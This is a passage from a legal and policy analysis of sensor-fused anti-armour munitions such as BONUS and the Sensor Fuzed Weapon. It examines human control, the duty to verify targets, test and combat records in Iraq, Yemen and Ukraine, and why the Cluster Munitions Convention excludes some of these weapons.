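Multiplying the area a weapon searches by the time it spends searching gives a rough comparison of how much different users have to foresee. Published sources differ on the search area for BONUS. The maker's 2002 presentation gives 32,000 square metres for each submunition, while BAE's web page gives the same figure for the shell's whole footprint. A circle 200 m across covers about 31,400 square metres, so the figure fits a single submunition better, and a cautious user would allow for twice that area when the two submunitions' circles do not overlap.

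For contrast, the last row of the table covers the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radars for hours. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a working paper on the law of targeting, cites a search time of 2.5 hours. The search box of 10 km by 10 km is an assumption used only to complete the calculation.

| Weapon | Area searched (square metres) | Time searching | Area × time (square metre-seconds) |
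|---|---|---|---|
| One BONUS submunition | 32,000 | 4 seconds | 128,000 |
| One BONUS shell, circles not overlapping | 64,000 | 4 seconds | 256,000 |
| One Sensor Fuzed Weapon | about 69,000 (460 m by 150 m) | 8 seconds | about 550,000 |
| A loitering munition over a 10 km by 10 km box | 100,000,000 | 2.5 hours | 900,000,000,000 |

The loitering munition's total is about 3.5 million times the BONUS shell's. Even if the assumed box were a hundred times too large, the ratio would still be about 35,000.

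The product does not show an important difference between area and time, though. A user can deal with a large area by looking at more ground, but can deal with a long period only by predicting who will arrive. On a quiet road with one civilian vehicle every 30 seconds, travelling at 50 km per hour, the vehicles are about 420 m apart. If the road runs through the middle of a BONUS circle, a vehicle will be inside about half the time, and the chance that another enters during the four-second search is about 13 per cent. A weapon that searches over the same road for 2.5 hours would meet about 300 vehicles. With BONUS, most of the danger comes from vehicles already there, which a drone crew can see.

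When the gunners fire, the crew cannot see which vehicles will be in the circle when the shell arrives. The weapon is active from the time of firing, and even at an average speed of 500 m per second, the shell needs 50 seconds to cover 25 km. A truck at 50 km per hour travels almost 700 m in that time. Any vehicle that the drone crew saw driving through the circle will have gone, and another may have taken its place. The commander therefore has to predict what will be there nearly a minute after firing, rather than the advertised four seconds. Passing on the report, laying the guns and firing add to the delay. A minute is still short enough for someone to check the approaches to a wood.

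### How BONUS answers the five questions

If the battery fires at the six tanks beside the wood, most of the answers are good. The target profile is fairly narrow, since an object must be both warm and shaped like an armoured vehicle to match it. The search covers a few hectares and ends within about a minute of firing. The commander's knowledge of the place depends on the drone crew's last look, and the crew has seen the actual vehicles.

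The weapon's behaviour is somewhat less certain. Jenzen-Jones notes that early versions of SADARM, an American shell of the same type, coped worse with bad weather and cluttered backgrounds and were in theory vulnerable to countermeasures. Wind can also make a submunition drift under its parachute, so that it searches a different circle from the one the gunners intended. BONUS drifts less because it uses small wings instead of a parachute and falls faster. But the shell is unguided, so the commander has to check a margin of ground around the intended circle. With a guidance kit, about half of the American bombs should land within 26 m of the aim point.

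Nobody can stop the weapon after the gunners fire, but in the case of the six tanks, the answers to the other questions mostly make up for this.

Suppose the commander has seen no tanks but has heard that an armoured battalion is hiding somewhere in a valley, and orders BONUS shells into the four woods where it is most likely to be. The shell still has the same two sensors, circles and four seconds. But the commander no longer knows which vehicles are there, and may be firing at a wood where villagers have hidden their cars and tractors. The commander now relies on the profile to determine whether there is a target at all, whereas with the six tanks the profile only had to determine which submunition hit which tank.

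### Who verifies a target that the user never sees

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. With a BONUS shell, the last check on the vehicle happens in mid-air, without human involvement. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can have fulfilled the duty in that case and, if so, who.

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Sari calls the last part "individuation". The paper applies this scheme to two Israeli weapons, the Harpy and a guided bomb with image recognition, but the scheme applies just as well to a sensor-fused shell.

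| Part of the duty | Before the guns fire | After the guns fire |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The drone crew reports what is on the ground | The sensors measure the heat and shape of objects in the circle |
| Judging reliability | Staff consider how recent and credible the report is | The submunition compares both readings with the profile |
| Deciding legal status | People classify enemy tanks as military objectives | Nothing further happens |
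| Individuation | The commander identifies a group of tanks, at most | The match settles which vehicle the submunition hits |

The Harpy homes in on a hostile radar signal, which is what makes the radar a target. A sensor-fused shell detects heat and shape, which are less direct evidence because a vehicle can have both without being an enemy tank. In this respect the shell is closer to the bomb with image recognition, which relies on proxies for the legally relevant features. But the features the shell detects are simple, so a user can learn what they are.

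Sari's main claim is that the duty to verify applies to the specific object attacked, not to its category. A person can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object under the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have read the rules on distinction in a similarly specific way. In 2009 an appeals chamber rejected an attempt by the defence of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and insisted on distinguishing civilians from combatants case by case. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the verification when activating a weapon that will choose its own target, because there is not yet a specific object to verify.

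This contradicts the ICRC's view that people must have made all the legal assessments by the time of activation. Sari argues that this view is unstable, because if only people may verify targets, and nobody can verify an unknown object in advance, then no weapon that selects its own target could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not. Sari would instead allow a machine to do parts of the verification if it can meet the standard the law requires of people.

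This argument is strong for the valley but weaker for the six tanks. If the drone crew has looked at every vehicle within reach and all six are enemy tanks, it has verified whichever one the submunition hits, without knowing which it will be. Advance verification becomes impossible when the set of possible targets is open-ended, as it usually is in a long search. So the ICRC's demand can be met for a weapon that searches briefly over ground that people have just examined. Sari might reply that the commander has then chosen the targets in advance and the weapon has selected nothing that matters legally. For this kind of attack, the two views lead to much the same result.

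It is also hard to settle how certain the identification of a target must be, whether a commander or a sensor makes it. Sari finds that national manuals set different standards. Norway's requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, France's requires "reasonable certainty", and Britain's requires the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial. Sari thinks the right level of certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A machine could follow the rule on doubt by holding fire when its confidence is too low, and BONUS does something like this when an object passes the heat test but fails the shape test. But a threshold fixed before firing is the same over a desert as at the edge of a town, so only the person who chooses the place can adjust for the difference.

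The warhead decides even less about proportionality. Sari considers three ways of dealing with legal judgements that arise after activation. The weapon could send its information back to a person, make the judgement itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. A heat reading and a shape don't help with any of these. If a bus is standing beside a tank, the tank still matches the target profile, and the submunition fires. The commander can therefore comply only by using the weapon where such a situation is very unlikely. For this weapon, that is close in practice to the ICRC's recommendation to use autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, although Sari rejects the ICRC's reasoning.

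### Objects that are military "by nature"

The ICRC also wants a treaty to limit these weapons to attacking objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, armoured troop carriers, military radars, fighter jets and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying temporarily, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Each can lose that status when the troops move on, and a sensor that recognises a hotel or a bridge will not detect the change.

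A tank's status is more stable. If it was a military objective when the guns fired, it will almost certainly still be one a minute later. The rule would therefore favour the anti-armour version of these munitions and exclude versions that accept any warm vehicle as a target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) similarly proposes that governments attach the rules to the target profile, because weapons built very differently all depend on one.

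The limit is sensible, but it concerns what the user means to attack, whereas the sensor responds only to what it measures. A government could declare that its munition is only for tanks and still fit it with a heat sensor that buses also trigger. To have much effect, the rule would have to cover everything that matches the target profile in the places where the army expects to fight. Even then, it would not exclude every unlawful target. An armoured ambulance is not a military objective, and a tank stops being a lawful target if destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage, for instance because its crew has abandoned it and the advancing attackers can tow it away.

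### Is this enough control?

Defenders of these weapons can argue that to destroy six tanks with ordinary shells, the battery might have to bombard the whole edge of the wood, and every shell would explode whether or not a tank was near it. The sensor-fused shell fires at a vehicle only if two separate measurements agree, and a person has chosen where and when to fire it, with good reason to believe that the vehicles there are tanks. Jenzen-Jones argues that, used with the same care as any other munition, these weapons are likely to do less harm to civilians in the target area. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who are strict about autonomy, allow an exception when the limits of space and time are tight enough that the choice of target can be traced to a person. Two submunitions that search for four seconds over a column somebody is watching are about as good a candidate for that exception as any.

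No gunner can call back an ordinary shell either, so lack of recall is a fairly weak objection to sensor-fused munitions. The risk to a civilian vehicle that fits the target profile is a more serious difference. An ordinary shell aimed at the tanks will probably miss a truck 80 m away. A sensor-fused submunition may find the truck and aim at it, and the maker claims in its data sheet that each shell hits at least one target. Compared with a barrage, the weapon is much safer for civilian vehicles that do not match the profile but much more dangerous for those that do. Whether the sensor protects or endangers civilians overall depends on the profile and the traffic, and a commander cannot judge this without knowing both.

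After the attack, investigators will probably never recover the sensor reading that led the submunition to a bus, because it destroys its own sensors when it fires. They can still ask why the commander chose that wood, what the drone crew had seen and whether anyone had warned the battery about buses. The commander's reasons for choosing the place are therefore the main evidence of control and the main basis for holding anyone responsible.

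Control seems adequate when BONUS, which has two sensors, is fired away from traffic and within a minute or so of a clear look at a group of tanks. It is not adequate when a heat-only munition is fired at woods where tanks might be hiding, or when forty warheads are released over a road that civilians are still using. The weapon is most useful where control is weakest, because a commander who can see little has more reason to let the warhead look for the target but knows less about what it will find. When a drone crew can see six parked tanks, it can often direct a separate guided weapon at each, and Sari holds that people must verify targets where they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine. In some attacks the battery would still have a sound military reason to use sensor-fused submunitions, because they can hit several tanks almost at once, and the other five would drive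 off while it dealt with the first.

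## How sensor-fused munitions have performed in tests and in war

A commander can predict what a sensor-fused warhead will hit only if someone has observed how it behaves. The public evidence comes from tests at American ranges, mostly in the 1990s, and from the few wars in which armies have used these weapons.

Only some of the failures in that evidence bear on control. Control is directly at issue when a warhead strikes the wrong object, such as a bus whose heat and shape fit the target profile, or when it strikes the intended kind of target in the wrong circumstances, such as an army truck in which a family is fleeing. A warhead that fails to explode is dangerous because a child may later pick it up, but this has little to do with who chose the target. Testers and investigators have published much more about duds and misses than about strikes on the wrong object or in the wrong circumstances.

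### SADARM on the range

*Sense and Destroy Armor* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes the early trials of SADARM, an American shell with two sensor-fused submunitions. In reliability tests that began in February 1992, the Army fired 46 submunitions. Seven worked, 36 had at least one fault, and the Army did not score the other three. Engineers traced the faults to 39 causes and later concluded that they had fixed them all.

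In June 1993 the Army began a trial meant to clear the shell for production. It planned to fire 72 submunitions and hit 24 targets, but stopped after firing 42. Nine had hit a target, eight had missed by up to 3 m and six had missed by more than 6 m. Twelve had self-destructed on the ground, and seven were duds.

The testers had arranged the vehicles so that each submunition would have two or three in view and should have fired. An Army team blamed faulty radar sensors for seven of the twelve self-destructions. A submunition that fails to fire at a tank does no harm to civilians, but these results show how hard it is to test whether a submunition will avoid firing at the wrong targets. If one passes over a bus without firing, it may have correctly rejected the bus as a target or it may be broken.

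DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, a 1998 assessment by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that the Army fired 13 shells at a range of about 15 km in 1994, after changes to the design. Their 26 submunitions scored 11 hits, which raised the hit rate from 21 per cent to 42 per cent. Some accounts give the score as 11 out of 13, or 85 per cent, which confuses shells with submunitions. Inside Defense reported that the maker, Aerojet, announced 79 per cent reliability after tests in Arizona. These were probably the same tests. Both figures may be correct, because a submunition can work as designed and still miss, but a commander deciding how many shells to fire would need to know the hit rate.

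Later trials showed that reliability depended heavily on range. DOT&E put the submunition's reliability at 73 per cent at 15 km but only 44 per cent at 18 km, against a requirement of 80 per cent. In July 1997, four of eleven shells failed to release their submunitions, and one of the four fell six kilometres short of the target. Engineers fixed that fault by adding threads to the joint between the shell's base and body. Before the fix, a commander could have inspected the target area carefully and still hit somewhere kilometres away.

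In August 1998, soldiers rather than engineers fired 120 shells at real vehicles in Alaska from 19.4 km away. They achieved fewer kills than required, and DOT&E judged the weapon not effective. In earlier trials, the engineers had aimed using wind measurements from the target area, which troops in combat would not have. The soldiers used measurements taken near their guns, and winds over the target made some submunitions miss. DOT&E was still assessing how much of the poor result came from wind, the enemy-style countermeasures around the targets, and unreliable submunitions.

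Wind matters more for control than the number of duds does, because it can carry submunitions away from the area the commander checked for civilians. Poor reliability affects control less directly. If a battery expects 44 per cent of its submunitions to work, it must fire about 1.8 times as many as it would at 80 per cent to get the same number of working ones. If more work than expected, more will be searching for targets than the commander planned for.

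### What the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's testers counted

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the American bomb with forty warheads, did better. According to GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991), it averaged about 60 per cent more kills per aircraft pass than the Air Force required in 27 tests with live warheads, and only five of those tests fell short of the requirement. The Air Force had also run ten tests with countermeasures meant to confuse the weapon, but had analysed only three.

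Most of these drops were from low altitude and at high speed, where the weapon works best. The Air Force relied on a computer model for the rest of the required range, which went up to 20,000 feet (about 6,100 m). The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1995) calculated that 93 per cent of the operational test drops, completed or planned, were from 3,000 feet or lower. By then the 1991 Gulf War had shown that ground fire often forces crews to release their bombs from higher up. DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)* recounts that the Pentagon's testers concluded in 1996 that the weapon was effective only from low altitude. It also describes bombs that opened too early, at high altitude, most probably because of a fuse. When a bomb opens early, the wind has more time to carry the submunitions away from the place the crew chose.

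The Air Force responded with a guidance kit and an improved warhead. According to Flight International, Textron said that in its first test the improved weapon scored four times as many hits as the existing one and immobilised more than twice as many targets. A later Pentagon test report, also called *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, states that the improved version met all its requirements in fiscal year 2002.

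Those requirements were measured in kills, and the Inspector General lists the vehicles the weapon was meant to kill. Tanks, armoured personnel carriers and armoured artillery were the primary targets, and "trucks and other support vehicles" were secondary. The improved version was also meant to do better against cooler and softer targets. Including trucks makes military sense because tanks cannot go far without fuel, but it brings the target profile closer to ordinary traffic. A warhead that hit a civilian lorry might have been working as designed, and only the person who chose the place and time of the attack could have prevented the strike.

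In 1990 the Inspector General asked for more realistic tests, with representative Soviet vehicles, heat signatures and terrain. The summary of that request does not mention civilian vehicles. The published results also do not give the rate at which warheads fire at things they should not hit, and measuring that rate would take many trials. A warhead that wrongly fires at one bus in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of passing over thirty buses without firing. To rule out an error rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence, testers would need about 300 passes without a mistake.

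### Iraq, 2003

American forces used both weapons during the invasion of Iraq. Jenzen-Jones describes the advance on Kirkuk in April 2003, when American and Kurdish troops met resistance along a four-kilometre ridge. John Knight, the sergeant directing the air strikes, called for 16 CBU-105s, the version of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon with the guidance kit, carrying 640 warheads in total. The targets were armoured vehicles, artillery, unarmoured support vehicles and soldiers on foot.

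Knight said that the bombs destroyed more vehicles in five minutes than 16 ordinary bombs could have, and praised their "zero dud rate". Both statements come from Textron's publicity, and Jenzen-Jones, though he thinks well of these weapons, says that evidence from real use clearly contradicts the claim of no duds. The account does not give the number or types of vehicles hit. A defended ridge favours such a weapon because most of what is on it is probably military, so success there is weak evidence of how the weapon would perform on a road with mixed civilian and military traffic.

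Two senior artillery officers reported that their division fired 108 SADARM shells and killed 48 vehicles, and that commanders asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery against stationary vehicles. That is 48 kills from 216 submunitions (two per shell), or 22 per cent. This rate does not measure how well the sensors worked, because some submunitions may have searched empty ground and several may have hit the same vehicle. The figures also do not show what the other 168 submunitions did. At least one failed to function, and a researcher from Human Rights Watch, an organisation that investigates abuses in war, photographed it.

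In 2008 Human Rights Watch told governments meeting in Wellington, New Zealand, that there was no public record of the impact of sensor-fused weapons in Iraq. It wrongly said that only one type had been used there, and it overlooked the officers' figures. But its objection holds for harm to civilians, because counting the vehicles that attackers believe they destroyed cannot replace inspecting the ground.

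### Yemen, from 2015

Investigators inspected strike sites in Yemen, where a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi forces in March 2015. Human Rights Watch (2015) examined the remains of a CBU-105 strike at the village of al-Amar. In February 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) described five such strikes, one of them documented by Amnesty International, and in May Human Rights Watch (2016) added a sixth. Human Rights Watch is not neutral, because it chairs a coalition that campaigns against cluster munitions, but it supports its findings with photographs, named witnesses and weapon remnants.

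In the table, a "canister" is one of the bomb's ten four-warhead submunitions.

| Strike | Physical evidence | Reported injuries | Possible military target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shaaf, 17 April 2015 | Video of parachutes and explosions in the air | None | None identified; dozens of buildings within 600 m |
| Al-Amar, 27 April 2015 | Canisters, some with warheads inside; six small craters in a road | Two or three people, at least two of them probably civilians | Army base 2 to 3 km away |
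| Sanhan, 21 May 2015 | Canisters, one with all four warheads inside | Ten guards | Guarded compound in a village where a former president allied with the Houthis owned a house |
| Harf Sofian, 29 June 2015 | One empty canister | None | None identified |
| Al-Hayma, 12 December 2015 | Bomb parts, a canister and a parachute | A woman and two children | Port partly occupied by Houthi forces |
| Amran, 15 February 2016 | Bomb casing; three canisters with warheads inside | None | Huts that Houthi forces reportedly occupied near a cement quarry |

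Nobody has published how many bombs the coalition dropped. In 2013 the Pentagon had ordered 1,300 of them for Saudi Arabia.

The evidence of duds is strong. The CBU-105 met a Pentagon standard of less than 1 per cent failure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*. But a guard at Sanhan reported at least 20 unexploded warheads, and a 1 per cent failure rate would produce 20 duds only from about 2,000 warheads, or fifty bombs. A photographer saw eleven canisters there, one more than a single bomb carries. If two bombs fell, at least a quarter of their warheads failed. This estimate relies on one guard's count, but photographs from three sites show warheads that never left their canisters.

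Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. The American export rule limits unexploded warheads "after arming", but Jenzen-Jones explains that a warhead cannot arm if its canister crashes intact. A bomb could therefore meet the rule and still leave explosives on a road. Bomb disposal specialists told Jenzen-Jones that the duds are far safer than those from other cluster munitions.

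It is less clear that unexploded warheads become harmless quickly. Textron promised in an information sheet, quoted by Truthout, that a timer would soon disable any unexploded warhead, "leaving a clean battlefield". A resident of al-Amar heard about 15 small explosions in the two hours after the parachutes came down, and about 20 more the next day. Human Rights Watch did not establish what caused the explosions, and aircraft had bombed the area dozens of times that day. If they came from CBU-105 warheads, both the self-destruct mechanism and the timer had failed.

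### Where the warheads came down

The strike at al-Hayma bears more directly on control. Witnesses saw about 20 parachutes fall towards the port. Less than five minutes later a second group of about 20 appeared, and the wind carried some of these towards a fishing village 1.5 km away. Explosions there wounded a 15-year-old boy, a four-year-old girl and the girl's mother, who lost part of a leg. Soldiers testing SADARM had already found that wind over the target could defeat careful aiming. At al-Hayma the wind seems to have carried some warheads outside the area the attackers had chosen.

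Human Rights Watch could not show that the sensors selected the houses. One resident said an object broke through the wall, landed about five metres away, seemed to move slowly whenever the resident moved, and exploded after about a minute. Human Rights Watch noted that these weapons cannot detect people. A warhead that detects a target fires from the air, so this one had probably not selected the house and had failed to destroy itself on time. Other warheads may have fired at something warm in the village, or may have exploded when they hit a wall. The result was the same for the people in the houses, but only a wrong selection would be evidence that the sensor could not tell a military vehicle from a civilian object.

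As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, none of the six strikes involved armoured vehicles, and researchers found no damaged armour at any of the sites. A Textron spokesman had said that the weapons "are made to target armored-vehicles". The Saudi military spokesman admitted only one use, in Hajjah in April 2015. Reports of his statements differ on the target, describing it as armoured vehicles, simply vehicles or, in a Human Rights Watch briefing note, a camp.

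The absence of damaged armour does not prove that no armour was there, because armies can tow wrecks away and researchers reached some sites only weeks later. The public also does not know what information the planners had. If they had none about armour in the quarry or at the port, releasing dozens of warheads and relying on the sensors to detect any targets would have been a failure of control, even if every warhead had worked perfectly.

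The least certain case is also the closest to one in which a weapon correctly detected its intended type of target but should not have attacked it. In August 2015, people in the area between Amran and Hajjah told Human Rights Watch that they had heard of cluster munitions hitting a military truck with a family inside. A local news outlet reported a similar incident on 21 May. Human Rights Watch thought this might be the strike the Saudis had admitted, although the dates differ, and it did not confirm which weapon hit the truck. If the story is true and the weapon was a CBU-105, the warhead hit the kind of vehicle it was designed to detect, and the truck's heat and shape would not have revealed the family inside.

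### Ukraine, since 2022

When Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021, no army had used BONUS or the German SMArt 155 in combat. Ukraine has since fired both at Russian forces, and Russia has used its SPBE-D submunitions, which it releases from a bomb that holds fifteen. Earlier submunitions of the SPBE family had appeared in Syria, where Jenzen-Jones documented one that failed to function in October 2015.

There appears to be no reliable public record of how many of these munitions either side has used in Ukraine, what they hit or how many failed. Drone footage can confirm that a particular tank exploded, but the units that release it have little reason to show a shell that found no target or hit a tractor by mistake. Even complete footage would not show which objects a sensor had scanned and rejected. Much of the fighting is along front lines that most civilians have left, so good performance there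 would not show how the same shells would perform over a road busy with civilian traffic.

### Why mistaken selections are hard to find

Duds are probably over-represented in the evidence from all these wars, because they remain on the ground with their markings and sensors intact. A warhead that fires at a bus leaves little except a burnt wreck, which many other weapons could have caused. Human Rights Watch and Jenzen-Jones describe no confirmed case of a sensor selecting a civilian vehicle, but this is only slightly reassuring, because investigators would have struggled to confirm one.

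In Wellington, Human Rights Watch argued that governments should have to prove that these weapons do not cause unacceptable harm to civilians. The demand is reasonable when it comes to the weapons selecting wrong targets, because only governments and manufacturers can run the necessary test. They would have to send warheads over buses, ambulances and tractors, check that the sensors were working, and count how often the warheads fired. Some may have done so in secret, and the Pentagon classified its figures on the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's lethality, so American commanders might know more than the public record shows. A foreign air force that buys the bomb depends on what the seller tells it, unless it runs the test itself.

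## Why the cluster munitions treaty permits some sensor-fused weapons

Governments had no published results of this kind in 2008, when they decided which sensor-fused munitions to ban under the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention is a treaty against bombs, shells and rockets that release smaller explosive munitions, called submunitions. Older cluster munitions scatter hundreds of them. The M26 rocket held about 640, based on production figures in Human Rights Watch's *Survey of Cluster Munitions Produced and Stockpiled* (2007). These submunitions explode on whatever they hit, or fail to explode and lie on the ground until somebody disturbs them.

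In February 2007, a group of governments meeting in Oslo promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", a commitment reproduced in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008). The wording left open whether some cluster munitions cause only acceptable harm. Governments argued about this for the next fifteen months, and sensor-fused weapons were the main candidates for exclusion from the ban.

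### The five conditions

Members of the treaty undertake never to use, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to help anyone else do so. The definition starts broadly, with any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kg each. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes munitions that have all of the following features, "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions":

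1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which permanently disables it by using up an essential component such as a battery.

A weapon that lacks even one of these features remains a cluster munition, and the treaty bans it. Jenzen-Jones applied the conditions to several sensor-fused weapons, with these results for three of them:

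| Condition | BONUS | SMArt 155 | Sensor Fuzed Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Meets it (2) | Meets it (2) | Fails (40) |
| More than 4 kg each | Meets it (6.5 kg) | Meets it (6 to 7 kg) | Fails (3.4 kg) |
| Designed to detect and engage a single target object | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it, though one warhead may hit several objects |
| Electronic self-destruction | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
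| Electronic self-deactivation | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Does the treaty ban it? | No | No | Yes |

Textron, which made the American bomb, counted the ten canisters as submunitions, but not the forty warheads they carry. On that view, the treaty would not cover the bomb, because its definition covers only submunitions under 20 kg and each canister weighs 29 kg. Jenzen-Jones rejects this view because the warheads fit the treaty's own description of an explosive submunition. Even a single canister dropped without the bomb would not qualify for the treaty's exemption, because its four warheads, though few enough, are each about 600 g under the minimum weight.

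The treaty bans a Russian bomb with fifteen SPBE-D submunitions only because of their number. It would permit a rocket carrying five of the same submunitions if they have a self-deactivating feature, which Jenzen-Jones could not confirm. The same sensor can therefore be in both a banned weapon and a permitted one. The treaty also sets no accuracy requirement for the carrier. Of the three weapons in the table, only the banned American bomb has a version with a guidance kit.

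Jenzen-Jones cites a complaint that the limits on number and weight are largely arbitrary, since neither "can be shown to avoid indiscriminate area effects". The complaint has some merit, because the limits apply to each munition rather than each attack. A battery that fires twenty BONUS shells at one wood releases forty submunitions, as many as one Sensor Fuzed Weapon does.

The limit on number, however, matters for human control. A battery firing twenty shells can stop after the third if a drone crew sees a bus arrive, but a pilot who has dropped the bomb cannot hold back any of its forty warheads. The treaty in effect allows sensors to choose at most nine targets after one human act.

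### Germany's argument and the reply

In February 2008, governments met in Wellington to prepare for the final negotiations. Thomas Frisch of Germany, whose industry makes SMArt 155, spoke of the "difference on the ground" in a presentation on sensor-fused weapons. In Dublin that May, Germany argued that the treaty should ban munitions that attack an area and allow those that attack a point. An M26 rocket endangers everyone in the area where its submunitions fall, because they can explode anywhere in it. A submunition that fires only at a vehicle it has detected should leave most of that area unharmed.

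Human Rights Watch replied in Wellington that this was only a "difference in theory". It argued that too little was known about these weapons and that most cluster munitions had not worked as manufacturers and armed forces advertised. Its survey from the year before found that manufacturers often claimed submunition failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while bomb disposal teams frequently reported 10 to 30 per cent. The Israeli maker of the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device, claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06 per cent. Norwegian and British tests of more than 20,000 M85s found rates of 1.3 to 2.3 per cent, roughly twenty to forty times higher, although the maker and the testers may have counted different failures.

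This record was a good reason to distrust promises about duds, and the unexploded warheads later found in Yemen supported that distrust. It was weaker evidence about target detection, because the older submunitions had no target-detecting sensors. On target detection, Human Rights Watch drew on another speaker, Colin King, who had noted that the "point target" could easily be a civilian vehicle. King also warned that a broad exclusion would let governments build less reliable weapons with far more submunitions. The limits on number and weight partly address his second concern, but none of the five conditions requires a sensor to distinguish a civilian vehicle from a military one.

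### How the conditions took shape in Dublin

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) covers the 26 May debate on the exclusion, four days before governments adopted the treaty. About a dozen governments, including Austria, Mexico and Zambia, opposed the exclusion or preferred to delete it. Venezuela said there was no evidence to rule out that a weapon meeting all the criteria could still be indiscriminate. Denmark, Finland, Japan and the Netherlands wanted to keep the exclusion.

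Norway proposed the weight condition, and France, Sweden and the ICRC supported it. The ICRC said it would stop governments from evading the limit on numbers. Spain called the number arbitrary, and Finland doubted that limits on number or weight would suit future technology. Germany suggested inserting "all", so that a weapon would have to meet every condition. Morocco found "point target" too vague. An informal group then suggested either defining the term as an attack on "a single object" or rewording the condition. The final text refers to a "single target object".

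According to an article in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, some of the governments that wanted an exclusion feared the ban would cover munitions they possessed. They formed a loose group, mainly of United States allies, in which France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were especially active. But they also gave up many munitions. France told the conference that it was withdrawing its M26 rockets, which made up more than 80 per cent of its cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's survey found that sensor-fused weapons were less than 1 per cent of American and German stocks, so a government could keep its sensor-fused shells and still destroy nearly all its other cluster munitions.

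In the whole debate, nobody asked whether a person should choose the vehicle that a submunition strikes.

### Why the sensor counts in the weapon's favour

The BONUS shell is legal for members of the cluster munitions treaty partly because its submunitions find their own targets. The treaty would ban the shell if engineers removed the sensors and let the submunitions explode on landing. Supporters of meaningful human control object to sensor-fused weapons because the submunitions find their own targets.

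The two positions are compatible because they compare the weapon with different alternatives. In Dublin, governments were comparing it with the M26 and similar weapons, whose submunitions explode whether they land on a tank, a bus or a garden. A sensor that prevents most strikes on empty ground and some on civilian vehicles is a clear improvement. Supporters of human control compare the weapon with a person who looks at a vehicle and decides whether to attack it. A sensor can do much better than random scattering and still do worse than that person. The treaty therefore gives a good reason to prefer BONUS to an M26, but it is little help in judging whether a commander who fires BONUS into an unobserved wood has enough control.

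### Did governments accept selection by sensor?

One could still read the exclusion as a decision that sensors may select targets within limits. Governments knew what they were excluding because they had heard presentations on the technology. *Cluster munitions*, an arms control course page on nonproliferation-elearning.eu, describes the definition as an attempt to leave out sensor-fused munitions with few submunitions and better reliability. Parliaments then wrote the conditions into national law, as in Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014).

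Members of the treaty have also kept and bought these weapons. Several hold BONUS, and Australia, Germany and Switzerland hold SMArt 155. Even the Cluster Munition Coalition, which wanted governments to delete the exclusion in 2008, now applies it. In a press release published by Mines Action Canada (2026), the coalition reported that no state was confirmed to have produced cluster munitions after joining the treaty. Sweden still makes BONUS, so this is true only if BONUS is not a cluster munition.

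This practice shows that members consider the weapons lawful to own, but not that they regard selection by sensor as sufficient human control. Excluding a weapon from a definition does not amount to approving how it works. Article 2 also excludes munitions that release smoke or flares, and nobody treats that as a ruling on when an army may use smoke. States that own BONUS could accept new limits on its use without contradicting the 2008 treaty.

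The text better supports the view that governments judged these weapons only on area effects and unexploded remains. Under Article 2(2)(c), the conditions are meant to avoid these two dangers. Spain listed the same two in Dublin, as does the summary of *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the treaty, by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The advocacy group Article 36 first published its demand for meaningful human control in 2013, after the treaty was adopted.

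The gaps in the five conditions also suggest that governments did not mean them to set the limits of acceptable target selection by sensor. The conditions do not limit the area a submunition may search, the time it may spend searching, or the kinds of object it may attack. An imaginary munition could release eight submunitions of 5 kg each, which would circle over a town for three hours, attack the first warm vehicle they each detected, and destroy themselves if they found none. With the required electronic features, this munition would meet all five conditions as fully as BONUS, which searches for only four seconds.

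The opening words of the exclusion can reasonably be read as a separate test, under which a munition with "indiscriminate area effects" stays banned whatever its features. Several governments had asked for wording based on a weapon's effects. Even on this reading, the ban may not cover the imaginary munition, because eight strikes on eight separate vehicles are quite unlike the explosions across a whole area that the delegates had in mind. If the vehicles were civilian, the strikes could be unlawful, but under the general law on attacks rather than this treaty.

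King's warning makes it harder to argue that governments overlooked the problem. They had heard that a sensor might target a civilian vehicle, and they adopted the exclusion without a condition to prevent it. They may have thought the general law on attacks was enough. The ICRC told the Dublin meeting that every weapon can be used indiscriminately and that no treaty can prevent all harm to civilians. It also recommended that governments keep the accuracy of the excluded weapons under review.

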